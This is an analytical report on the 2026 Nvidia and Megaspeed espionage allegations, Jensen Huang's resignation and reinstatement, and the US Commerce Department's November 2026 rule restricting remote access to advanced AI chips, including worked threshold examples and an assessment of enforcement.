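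The evidence that she sought Nvidia's help is stronger. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter testified that in 2025 he learned of a meeting where she, Huang, two other senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed Singapore's investigation of her. Teter understood that the Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to her and to a Megaspeed lawyer, then asked US export officials about their own investigation. They replied that it would be "highly unusual" to tell him about it.

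In May 2026, while Huang was in Beijing, she also asked a group of Nvidia employees for a job in government affairs in China, according to the same summary, but did not get it. An intelligence service would value someone in such a job. But an executive whose company was in trouble would also look for work and ask powerful contacts for help, so neither episode is much evidence of spying. The episodes do make Rizzo's claim about lobbying look narrow. Even if no customer asked Nvidia to change American policy on China, this customer's legal troubles led Nvidia's top lawyer to question American officials.

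It is even harder to show that she influenced Huang's views. He had pushed Washington for years to allow more sales to China, and he told the House committees that selling China Blackwell chips, which are newer and more powerful than the H200, would be good for America. A spy might have wanted him to take this position, but Nvidia stood to make a great deal of money from such sales, which was reason enough for him to favor them.

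No public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knew of any link between Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence. The House chairmen instead accused him of "willful blindness", which is easier to support because he had good reason to be suspicious by the end of 2025. By then, the US and Singapore were investigating Megaspeed, Nvidia had cut it off, and the *Times* had written about its connections to the Chinese state. He told the House committees that he was unaware even that Chinese intelligence was interested in his technology. This is hard to believe of the head of Nvidia, and if it is true, he was remarkably careless.

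The main evidence that secrets might have passed is her access to Huang's devices. On 1 December the committee said in its summary that she had "unmonitored access" at least once, in China, to a smartphone and a computer containing sensitive Nvidia business information. Three days later its index to the transcript used the weaker phrase "could have had access". Either way, this is evidence of a real opportunity for theft, not of theft itself. In the Xu case, for example, the Justice Department said that Xu's colleagues copied visitors' computers in hotel rooms while the visitors were at dinner. A forensic examination of Huang's devices might show whether anyone copied them. His messages may be of less use, because he testified that he routinely deletes them.

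Megaspeed may have diverted some chips without any help from a spy. It began buying from Nvidia in 2024, after the two Huangs came into contact but, by Jensen Huang's dates, months before the affair. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed during the affair, so she either did not try to keep the sales going or failed. Affiliated companies kept buying, but poor compliance is enough to explain that. Teter testified that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that sell its products in Southeast Asia about the block.

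### Bessent's "canard"

Bessent played down the spying story on CBS's *Face the Nation* on 22 November, three days after the Shenzhen meeting. He suggested that Alice Huang was "kind of a canard", meaning a false or misleading story, according to CBS News' *Bessent says we "need answers" on role Nvidia played* (2026). He said the government needed answers about Nvidia's role in sending AI chips to China and wanted to know whether "malicious actors down at the bottom of the company" had broken the export rules.

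The administration had been in touch with Nvidia's leaders, but Bessent said the company had yet to explain how its chips reached China. A week earlier, on Fox News, he had given it ten days to answer questions about its compliance. He also withheld support for Huang's return as chief executive, saying investigations should finish before Nvidia chose a leader, according to Inquisitr's *Bessent withholds support for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia's board chose a leader without waiting for the investigations to finish.

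Bessent could have meant that the spying claim was false or that it was a distraction. His emphasis on the chips fits the second meaning better, and if he meant that, he had a good case. Huang has since admitted that smuggling happens, and prosecutors have brought charges. Chips that reach the Chinese military would do the same damage whether or not a spy was involved. Warren, who rarely agrees with Bessent, made much the same point when she opened the Senate hearing.

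But Bessent was not neutral. He had helped prepare the September summit with China, and a spying scandal threatened the truce. The story also embarrassed Trump if the *Times* is right that he knew about Alice Huang and did nothing. And Bessent was in a public quarrel with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He blamed Lutnick for not stopping chip exports to Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026). An inquiry into chip exports would embarrass the Commerce Department more than the White House.

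His phrase about the "bottom of the company" also fits poorly with Teter's later testimony that senior executives, including Huang, met Megaspeed in person to discuss an investigation. That testimony is a reason to ask what Nvidia's leaders knew, though it does not show that any of them broke the law.

Bessent has not publicly explained what he based his view on. If he had read the spring memo and found it unconvincing, his view would be real evidence against the allegation. Until he explains, his remark is a reason to be cautious about the anonymous officials' claims, but not to dismiss them.

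The two questions may also be hard to separate. If the ministry has a working group that both smuggles chips and gathers intelligence on the industry, Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang and Megaspeed's purchases could be parts of one operation. Bessent was right that the chips are the better place to start, because the evidence about them is easier to check. But investigators looking only at export compliance would have little reason to examine Jensen Huang's phone or ask why nobody warned him.

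## Huang's resignation and the dispute inside the US government

On 8 November 2026, two days after the second *Times* report, Nvidia announced that its board was opening an independent investigation into the claim that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. A committee of independent directors would oversee it, with help from outside lawyers. The board said it had confidence in Huang and "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. Huang resigned four days later. By then, officials in Washington were arguing more about why the Commerce Department had not blacklisted Megaspeed than about Huang.

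### The resignation

Huang admitted to an affair in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company* on the day the board announced its investigation. On 10 November Nvidia said the independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, who once ran the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on 12 November, with immediate effect. Nvidia thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions" but gave no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her old job. Harvey Jones, a director and former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. The board began looking for a permanent chief executive inside and outside the company.

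It is unclear what changed in those four days. Wired reported that Huang had told the board there was nothing improper about the relationship, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). A false denial would have given the directors a reason to stop trusting him whether or not Alice Huang was a spy. But the board declared its confidence in him on the same day he admitted the affair, so the denial is probably not the whole explanation. On 10 November the *Times* also published its report on the halted Megaspeed inquiry, which drew the company itself into the scandal. The directors may have decided that they could not defend both Huang and Nvidia.

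### The reinstatement

On 17 November, Jones opened Nvidia's quarterly investor call by saying that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, as Huamani and Chan report in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Six days later, all ten directors voted to rehire him, and Nvidia announced that he had all three of his old positions back.

Trump had intervened in the meantime. On Sunday 22 November he posted that Huang's return "would be the best thing for the company" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The *Times* reported that Trump had asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. Over the weekend, Vance obtained two assurances the directors needed: that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security, and that he was not facing criminal charges (Newsroom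 America). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) also describes a weekend of planning by administration officials.

Nvidia acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government" but did not describe it. The White House evidently knew what the board was about to do. Shortly before the announcement, Trump told a PBS reporter that Huang was "back where he should be", then corrected himself to "he will be soon hopefully."

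The two assurances did not settle whether a foreign service had targeted Huang. The board had asked its investigators to examine that question, and they were still working on it. Trump also said the company should continue its internal investigation, but he described it as an inquiry into export-control compliance. Bessent also prioritized compliance, but Trump in practice overruled his call to wait for the results.

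Critics doubted that the board was independent enough to judge Huang. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve no more than eight years. Five of Nvidia's ten directors have served longer, three of them since 1993. The lead independent director, Stephen Neal, is chairman emeritus of Nvidia's longtime law firm.

The vote is a bigger problem than the long tenures. All ten directors have now publicly backed Huang, so a damaging finding would embarrass the people who commissioned the investigation. Kim may still produce a frank report, but the board would be under less pressure to publish it.

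Kathleen Day, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University's business school, said shareholders should demand a new board. Shareholders showed little sign of wanting one, and Nvidia's shares had their biggest rally in decades when Huang returned. Investors had good reason to welcome him back, since he had run the company for 33 years, but the rally doesn't show whether the company leaked secrets.

Other investigations are independent of the board. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating whether advanced chips or confidential information went to China and whether Nvidia misled investors and the public. Newsroom America, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the federal Securities and Exchange Commission is also examining Nvidia's disclosures. Bonta said Trump's intervention "does not bode well" for impartial federal law enforcement. His concern is reasonable because the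 Justice Department was still leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, when Trump declared that Nvidia's chief executive had done nothing wrong.

### The letters from Congress

On 5 November, before Huang had admitted anything, the Republican chairmen of three House committees wrote to ask him for a joint closed-door briefing on 18 November. They were John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. Huang had until 11 November to accept or offer another date, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026).

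The chairmen raised Huang's dealings with Alice Huang, whom their announcement called "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset", and Nvidia's protections against foreign espionage. They cited only "recent reports", so their letter is not independent evidence for the spying claim, although Crawford was in a better position than most to check the *Times* report. His committee oversees the intelligence agencies and can ask them for classified material.

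The chairmen wrote to Huang again on 12 November, the day after the deadline and the day he resigned. This time they also wrote to Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, and asked all three men to appear before Congress. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), they called the scandal "a prime example" of why Congress should pass four bills on chip controls as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. One of the four was Lawler's Remote Access Security Act.

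A fourth Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, joined them on 18 November, the day the others had hoped to question Huang. He asked Kress, Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for briefings, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*. The House inquiries, which had begun two weeks earlier with one executive's contacts, now extended to the department that regulates Nvidia's exports. Guthrie's letter to Nvidia raised its compliance with export law as well as its security controls.

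### The Situation Room exchange

The chairmen sent their first letter on the Thursday after the midterm elections. By one account, Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room the same day. Curi and Caputo (2026) broke the story in Axios on 11 November. According to a source briefed on the meeting, Bessent asked, "How come Megaspeed isn't on the entities list?" He meant the Entity List, the US export blacklist. Lutnick reportedly answered that he did not know and would look into it.

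Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said, "Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation." Axios could not immediately reach the Treasury's spokespeople.

Two days later Bessent discussed the disagreement on CNBC, but not the meeting. He said the Treasury, the State Department, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He told viewers to ask Commerce about its "internal processes". Lotz notes that he did not deny the reports of tension with Lutnick.

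The reported exchange in the Situation Room remains unproven, but the underlying disagreement is much better established. Someone briefed on a meeting may not have attended it, and the quotations could have changed in the retelling. Eichamer denied the conversation, but not that other departments wanted Megaspeed on the list. Bessent has said publicly that they did, and he named three departments besides his own, any of which could contradict him if he were wrong.

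Blacklisting a company is a joint decision. Commerce leads a committee that includes State, Defense and Energy, and consults the Treasury when appropriate (Curi and Caputo). If State and Defense both favored the listing, they could have said so in that committee. Bessent did not say whether the committee had ever voted on Megaspeed or whether Commerce had kept the question off its agenda.

Bessent also had a motive to blame Lutnick. Both men had wanted to be Treasury secretary, and they clashed over trade after Trump chose Bessent. Reporters were asking why the administration had done nothing about Megaspeed, so it suited Bessent to blame another department.

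### Why Commerce held back

Axios's sources said White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers to act since the fall of 2025, and that in May 2026, ahead of a trip to China, Lutnick received a memo on the matter drafted by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. This is probably the spring memo about Alice Huang that TechSpot describes. The sources said Kessler also heard repeated warnings in meetings of deputies but answered, "That's a decision for the secretary."

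If this account is right, Lutnick had known about the problem for at least six months, and his reported reply to Bessent was at best incomplete. The sources said Lutnick had spent the past year "undoing" other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared they would escalate the trade war with China.

Trump gave a similar explanation on 16 November, as he left for Asia. Tang reports that he acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump said the US had a very good relationship with China at the moment, and "I understand both sides of it." He did not say Lutnick had made a mistake.

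The remark makes Lutnick look less like a rogue official. According to the *Times*, Trump had declined to act on Alice Huang a year earlier, partly for the same reason. Commerce had also been cautious about acting against Chinese companies in general. Curi and Caputo found from the Federal Register that the department had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year. Lutnick's inaction on Megaspeed fits this broader policy, which the president seems to have shared. Bessent's complaint against Lutnick was largely about a policy that Trump had allowed.

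The criminal investigation is a more innocent explanation, but a weak one. Prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to hold back so that a suspect does not destroy evidence or move money. But Megaspeed had known it was under suspicion since at least the June 2025 inspection, so the need for secrecy does not justify keeping it off a blacklist for another 17 months. Commerce also did not give this reason when Axios asked about the meeting.

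Lutnick kept his job and went to China with Trump. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) described this as a sign that the president still supported him. But his department had lost control of the next major decision on chips.

### Whether the scandal caused the remote access rule

BIS released the remote access rule on the day Trump left for Asia. That was 18 days after the first report about Alice Huang, five days after the Axios story and four days after Huang resigned. Reuters wrote that Commerce was "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

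Timing alone is weak evidence, because so much happened in those weeks. The rule's authorship is stronger evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their rules, and chip export controls are usually the work of BIS, not the Treasury.

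The announcement also closely fits the dispute over Megaspeed. Bessent heads the Treasury, and Rubio, as national security adviser, runs the council's staff. Axios reported that one of them had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed and the other had written the memo warning about it. The officials who had lost patience with Commerce appear to have written the rule themselves and had Commerce publish it.

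BIS has not explained why it mentioned the authorship. Given the public quarrel, the Treasury may have wanted credit for acting, or Commerce may have wanted China and the chip companies to know whom to blame.

Work on the rule also appears to have begun before the scandal. Lawler introduced his bill in 2025, and the House passed it before the rule came out. In May 2025, BIS promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule has separate provisions for data centers, particular countries and different kinds of customers. Officials are unlikely to have written all of this in 18 days, so they probably worked from earlier drafts.

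These facts explain where the idea came from, but not why the rule appeared in November 2026. The administration had been promising a replacement for 18 months. Reuters writes that during that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies use. BIS was not waiting for Lawler's bill either, because it issued the rule before the bill became law.

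By mid-November the three House chairmen were citing Huang and Megaspeed as reasons to include the bill in the defense bill. An administration that expects Congress to legislate has reason to act first, because it can later change its own rule but can't change a law without Congress. It is not known whether this worried the White House.

Domestic pressure explains the release of a major chip rule three days before the Shenzhen summit better than bargaining with Xi does. Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi, presumably to gain leverage. But on the day of the release, Trump was praising relations with China and sympathizing with Lutnick's wish to protect them. His administration had held back from acting against Chinese companies for at least a year to protect those relations, and the rule went against that policy.

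In October 2025 the *Times* published its long investigation of Megaspeed. Officials then spent a year urging Commerce to act, according to Axios, but no rule followed. After the spying allegation and Huang's resignation brought Megaspeed back into the news, the rule came out within three weeks. Other things had changed by then, including the midterm elections, but the timing also suggests that the allegation about Huang helped bring about a rule that the evidence about chips had not produced by itself.

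The scandal therefore probably determined when the rule came out and who wrote it, but the rule's central idea was already more than a year old. Dated drafts would be the best test of how much the scandal mattered. If the Treasury was circulating a draft in September, the scandal only sped up the rule. If its officials started writing after Bessent's reported exchange with Lutnick on 5 November, the allegation about Huang contributed much more.

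## The US rule of 16 November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

The remote access rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center abroad, or to reassign chips already there, if the data center will supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. It does not ban Chinese companies from renting American chips. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to five more countries, tightens the checks on chip factories and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

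BIS released the 132-page rule on Monday 16 November 2026, shortly after The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it was nearly finished. The rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Its citation is 91 FR 74970, as Gayed (2026) notes in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, because the last day of the 60-day comment period is a federal holiday.

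The rule is an "interim final rule", which applies at once and which the agency may revise after reading the comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice, and that agencies often reserve this kind of rule for emergencies. It is fairly normal for chip controls, and BIS used the same procedure in January 2025 for its rule on chip factories.

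### How the data-center control works

For almost two decades, BIS held that selling computing power over a network was not an export. It took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing this position without entirely reversing it. A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, attaches the license requirement to the chips, and BIS did not declare the rental itself an export. The section is an "end-use control", which means a shipment can need a license because of what the recipient will do with the goods.

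The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, many companies were unsure whether the earlier requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*. Nobody knew how many chips Chinese subsidiaries had bought in the meantime, and the guidance did not require data centers to stop using them, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* points out. The November rule extends the controls from Chinese companies that buy chips abroad to those that rent them.

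Section 744.24 covers the main category of advanced chips, a group of somewhat less powerful ones, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory. Morrison Foerster also notes that the control has no *de minimis* level, the share of American content below which a foreign product normally escapes US export controls. An American chip therefore remains controlled even inside a server that a Taiwanese company built.

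A company needs a license if, when it ships or transfers the chips, it has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply Chinese customers above the threshold. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out, for example by choosing not to ask who the final customer is. The rule directs data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any Chinese ownership or control.

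The rule covers access by companies that are headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The data center can be anywhere. The rule mainly targets data centers outside the embargoed countries that serve customers from those countries, although Johnson describes the restricted data centers as being inside them. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the control simply by renting through a middleman.

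This makes the argument over who owns Megaspeed less important, because under § 744.24 it is enough that the customer is Chinese. If the *Times* is right that Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba, which is based in Hangzhou, a similar arrangement above the threshold would now need a license.

### The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP

The license requirement applies when a data center provides Chinese customers with more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of the chips. The H200 and H100 differ mainly in their memory, so both have a TPP of 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so the 759th chip crosses the threshold.

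The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 36,000. It takes fewer than half as many B200s to reach the limit. The table also includes the A100, an older chip that the first controls in 2022 kept out of China.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Standard eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
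| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

These are small numbers for a commercial data center, where a single customer may rent thousands of chips. But a Chinese company can stay under the threshold and still train a model that was impressive at the end of 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At that rate, 758 H100s would need about five months. They could not train a leading model of late 2026 in any reasonable time.

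TPP measures speed, not the amount of computation done. A customer that rents 700 H200s for a year gets about 24 times as much computation as one that rents 1,500 for a week, but only the second customer exceeds the threshold.

It also matters whether a data center must add together the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers, because ten companies with 500 H200s each would be well below the limit individually but far above it as a group. The rule's summary refers to computing power for "companies", while its background section refers to "an entity". The word "aggregate" suggests that BIS will count the customers together. So does Morrison Foerster's advice that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that assumed otherwise would take a considerable risk.

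The same total applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the threshold by putting 700 chips in each of several buildings and connecting them with fast cables. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how sites are added together as key subjects for industry comments.

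### An example

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data center with 2,000 H200s. It rents 700 of them to an AI developer in Shanghai and the other 1,300 to a software company in California. Only the Shanghai developer's share counts, which is 700 × 15,824, or about 11.1 million, so § 744.24 does not require a license. Fairly small changes to the arrangement would make one necessary.

| Change | TPP for the Shanghai developer | License needed under § 744.24? |
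|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 million | No |
| It takes over 100 of the American customer's chips | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The operator replaces its 700 H200s with 350 B200s | 12.6 million | Yes |
| It rents 400 H200s at each of two linked sites instead | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The American customer resells it time on 100 chips, and the operator knows | 12.7 million | Yes |
| It rents 800 H200s, but only to recommend products to online shoppers | 12.7 million | No |

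When the Shanghai developer takes over the 100 chips, the rule treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia, even though no hardware moves. The operator must get a license first. It makes no difference that Nvidia sold the chips lawfully or that the operator bought them from someone else.

In practice, many cloud operators let all customers draw on a shared pool of chips rather than assigning particular chips to each one. If the Shanghai developer could use up to 1,500 chips at busy times, the operator would have trouble showing that it supplied only 700. Keeping a separate group of machines for Chinese customers, with a fixed limit, would make the number much easier to prove.

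### Recommender systems, license reviews and the 90 days

The last row of the table reflects an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or posts that each user sees. BIS reasons that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The exemption could benefit companies such as Alibaba, a large online retailer, and ByteDance, which developed TikTok.

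The exemption will be hard to police because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. The same H200 can rank videos or train a language model. Operators often promise not to look at customers' data, and many could not easily tell these jobs apart even if they looked. They could demand written assurances or watch for the long, steady, closely coordinated runs typical of training large models. But recommender systems need training too, so this would catch only careless customers.

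BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption that it will refuse them. It could approve a rental by a Chinese game company and reject one by a developer with military customers. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China takes the same approach and already requires recipients to screen for unauthorized remote users, according to the Federal Register (2026).

Because officials review applications case by case, the same rule could lead to almost no approvals or a great many, depending on who is in charge and how relations with China are going. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, emphasizes the discretion the rule gives to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but Commerce issues the licenses. The number of licenses BIS grants in 2027 will be a better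 guide to how strict the rule is than its wording.

Data centers that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so a slow review could hurt an operator that did everything right. Separately, the rule gives some shipments already on their way a 30-day grace period.

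The threatened penalty for missing the February deadline is "future export restrictions". That is serious for an operator that plans to buy more American chips, but less so for one that already has enough for the next few years. An operator could keep its Chinese customer, run its existing chips until they are out of date and never order from Nvidia again. Few large cloud companies would accept this, but a company set up to serve one Chinese customer might.

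### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS also claimed in the rule that some data centers were already breaking the law when they rented chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

BIS probably has its strongest case where an operator bought chips for one particular Chinese customer, because selling them directly to that customer would have required a license. If Alibaba, for example, chose the chips, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them, an official could argue that Alibaba was the real recipient and the data center was only keeping the chips for it. The *Times* made a similar distinction in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed.

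The case against BIS rests largely on the agency's own record. In opinions issued in 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that computing power was not an export, and cloud companies built businesses on that advice. Congress also thought there was a gap in the rules. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access to* describes the bill as following nearly twenty years in which providing cloud computing did not count as an export. If the old rules had already covered ordinary rentals, neither the bill nor § 744.24 would have been necessary.

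Ordinary cloud rentals before November 2026 were therefore probably legal. It is less clear whether purchases on behalf of a specific Chinese customer were legal, and a court would need to see the contracts to decide.

The claim could also undermine the 90-day deadline. To apply for a license, an operator has to tell BIS that it has been renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies. If BIS thinks some of those rentals were illegal, it might use the application as evidence against the operator. A cautious lawyer might advise an operator to drop its Chinese customers quietly instead of applying. That would serve the rule's purpose, but BIS would learn less about who had been using the chips. A promise not to punish operators that come forward would help.

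### Licenses for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires sellers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Four of the five are in Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed operates. The rule also restores older license requirements for several other groups of countries.

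The hypothetical Malaysian data center would therefore need a license for its next order of H200s even if it had no Chinese customers. This requirement may affect more companies than § 744.24 does. It is also easier to enforce, because BIS can tell that the chips are going to Malaysia without establishing who will use them.

Companies headquartered in the United States, and subsidiaries of American parents, do not need this license if the exporter, reexporter or transferor meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centers in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a BIS license. The American company still needs a license under the data-center control, § 744.24, if it supplies Chinese customers above the threshold.

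A reasonable security argument for the exclusion is that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. The exclusion also obviously benefits them commercially. A Singaporean cloud company with an excellent compliance record will struggle to see why its chips are more likely to go missing than an American rival's.

The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio currently holds both jobs. The power to add countries is useful because smugglers may set up front companies elsewhere if shipments through Malaysia become difficult.

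BIS also threatened governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could face blacklisting or temporary export bans. The import restrictions might hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with the chip trade. The threat gives governments a reason to inspect data centers themselves, but it will be credible only if Washington is willing to damage its relations with countries whose help it needs.

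### Chip factories and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. The factory may not know what a design is for or who is behind the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) addressed this by reversing the burden of proof. Factories and packaging companies, which turn finished pieces of silicon into usable chips, must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless they can show otherwise.

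In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption. The chip's designer could be on the bureau's approved list, the designer could meet the criteria to count as "authorized", or an approved company could package the chip. The November rule removes some of these options for designers that are located, or have a parent company, in places where AI chips need a license. A factory that receives an order from such a designer will more often have to treat the chip as controlled, even if the designer says it is for something harmless.

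This part of the rule blocks one alternative to remote access, though it does not cover remote access itself. It may also delay honest chip designers in the affected countries, because they now have fewer ways to show that their products are not AI chips.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, removing its worldwide license requirement, several exceptions to that requirement, and the export category for AI model weights. BIS kept its authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, regardless of their destination. Morrison Foerster calls this combination "a major development".

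The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training powerful models on American chips abroad. But because the US has repealed its specific export category for model weights, a Chinese developer that rents a legal amount of computing power can still download its model when training ends.

### Likely effect on Chinese AI companies

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Large Chinese developers that planned to rent thousands of Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia have the most to lose from the rule, while smaller ones may never reach its threshold.

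The rule will also take time to have an effect. Chinese companies keep the models they have already trained, and existing rentals can continue until at least February. After that, a developer can apply for a license, use Chinese chips or buy licensed H200s. Each option is likely to be slower, less certain or less powerful than renting the newest Nvidia chips. The rule will probably raise costs and slow growth, but is unlikely to stop any large Chinese company from training models.

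A developer could also try to stay below the threshold on paper. Earlier chip controls have a poor record of preventing this. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS's first rule underestimated what a developer could do by combining many weaker chips, and relied too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or change after a sale. The new threshold avoids both mistakes because it adds all the chips together and does not depend on link speed.

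But it introduces a different weakness, because a developer could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators, for 7,000 in total. No operator would exceed the threshold or know about the other nine, and their data centers would not be linked in the ordinary sense. Training one large model this way would be slow because the sites would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. Running a finished model would be easy, since each site could answer different users' questions, and so would testing many small models at once. BIS could count each Chinese customer's rentals across all operators, but the operators would then need a way to share customer information.

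The headquarters test may be another weak point. Someone can found a company in Singapore with Chinese money and engineers, and its registered address will not show this. The required checks on ownership and control should catch the simplest cases, but Megaspeed's history suggests they will miss others. Journalists and investigators have spent more than a year trying to establish who owns that company and still do not agree.

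Chinese companies could apparently still rent thousands of chips in data centers inside the US. BIS describes the control as applying to "overseas data centers", and the license requirement covers only chips that leave the US or change use in a foreign country. This gap is odd because the rule is meant to keep the same companies from using the same chips in countries such as Malaysia. The bill in Congress would address access to computing power hosted in the US, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Some Chinese companies may avoid American data centers anyway, because US investigators can search them with a warrant.

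### Can BIS enforce it?

In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that cloud controls would work only if their scope was right and their enforcement was technically robust. The rule defines its scope fairly precisely, but its enforcement depends heavily on what companies choose to report.

Illegal rentals are harder to detect than smuggling. An inspector who visits a data center can discover that a server sent to China is missing, but a server rented to a Chinese company is still there. The evidence of the rental is in contracts, payments and network records, which may be in several countries and may name only a middleman. American officials have no general right to search a data center in Malaysia, and they needed Singapore's help to inspect Megaspeed.

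The Megaspeed case also shows how slow enforcement can be. Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024 but did not blacklist it until late November 2026. Politics caused much of the delay, but even a willing agency would struggle to examine every large cloud customer in five countries. BIS now also has to process the new licenses, which will leave less time for investigations unless it gets more staff.

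Nvidia and the server makers are in a better position to notice problems, because they know who ordered the chips and often service them afterward. The rule's broad definition of knowledge gives them a reason to look, but a thorough check can lose them a very large sale. One successful case against a seller that ignored obvious warning signs would probably improve compliance more than adding many more rules.

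### Reactions in Congress, industry and the affected countries

On the day the rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). The announcement's title overstates the rule's effect. The rule narrows the loophole, but rentals below the threshold remain legal and larger ones are possible with a license.

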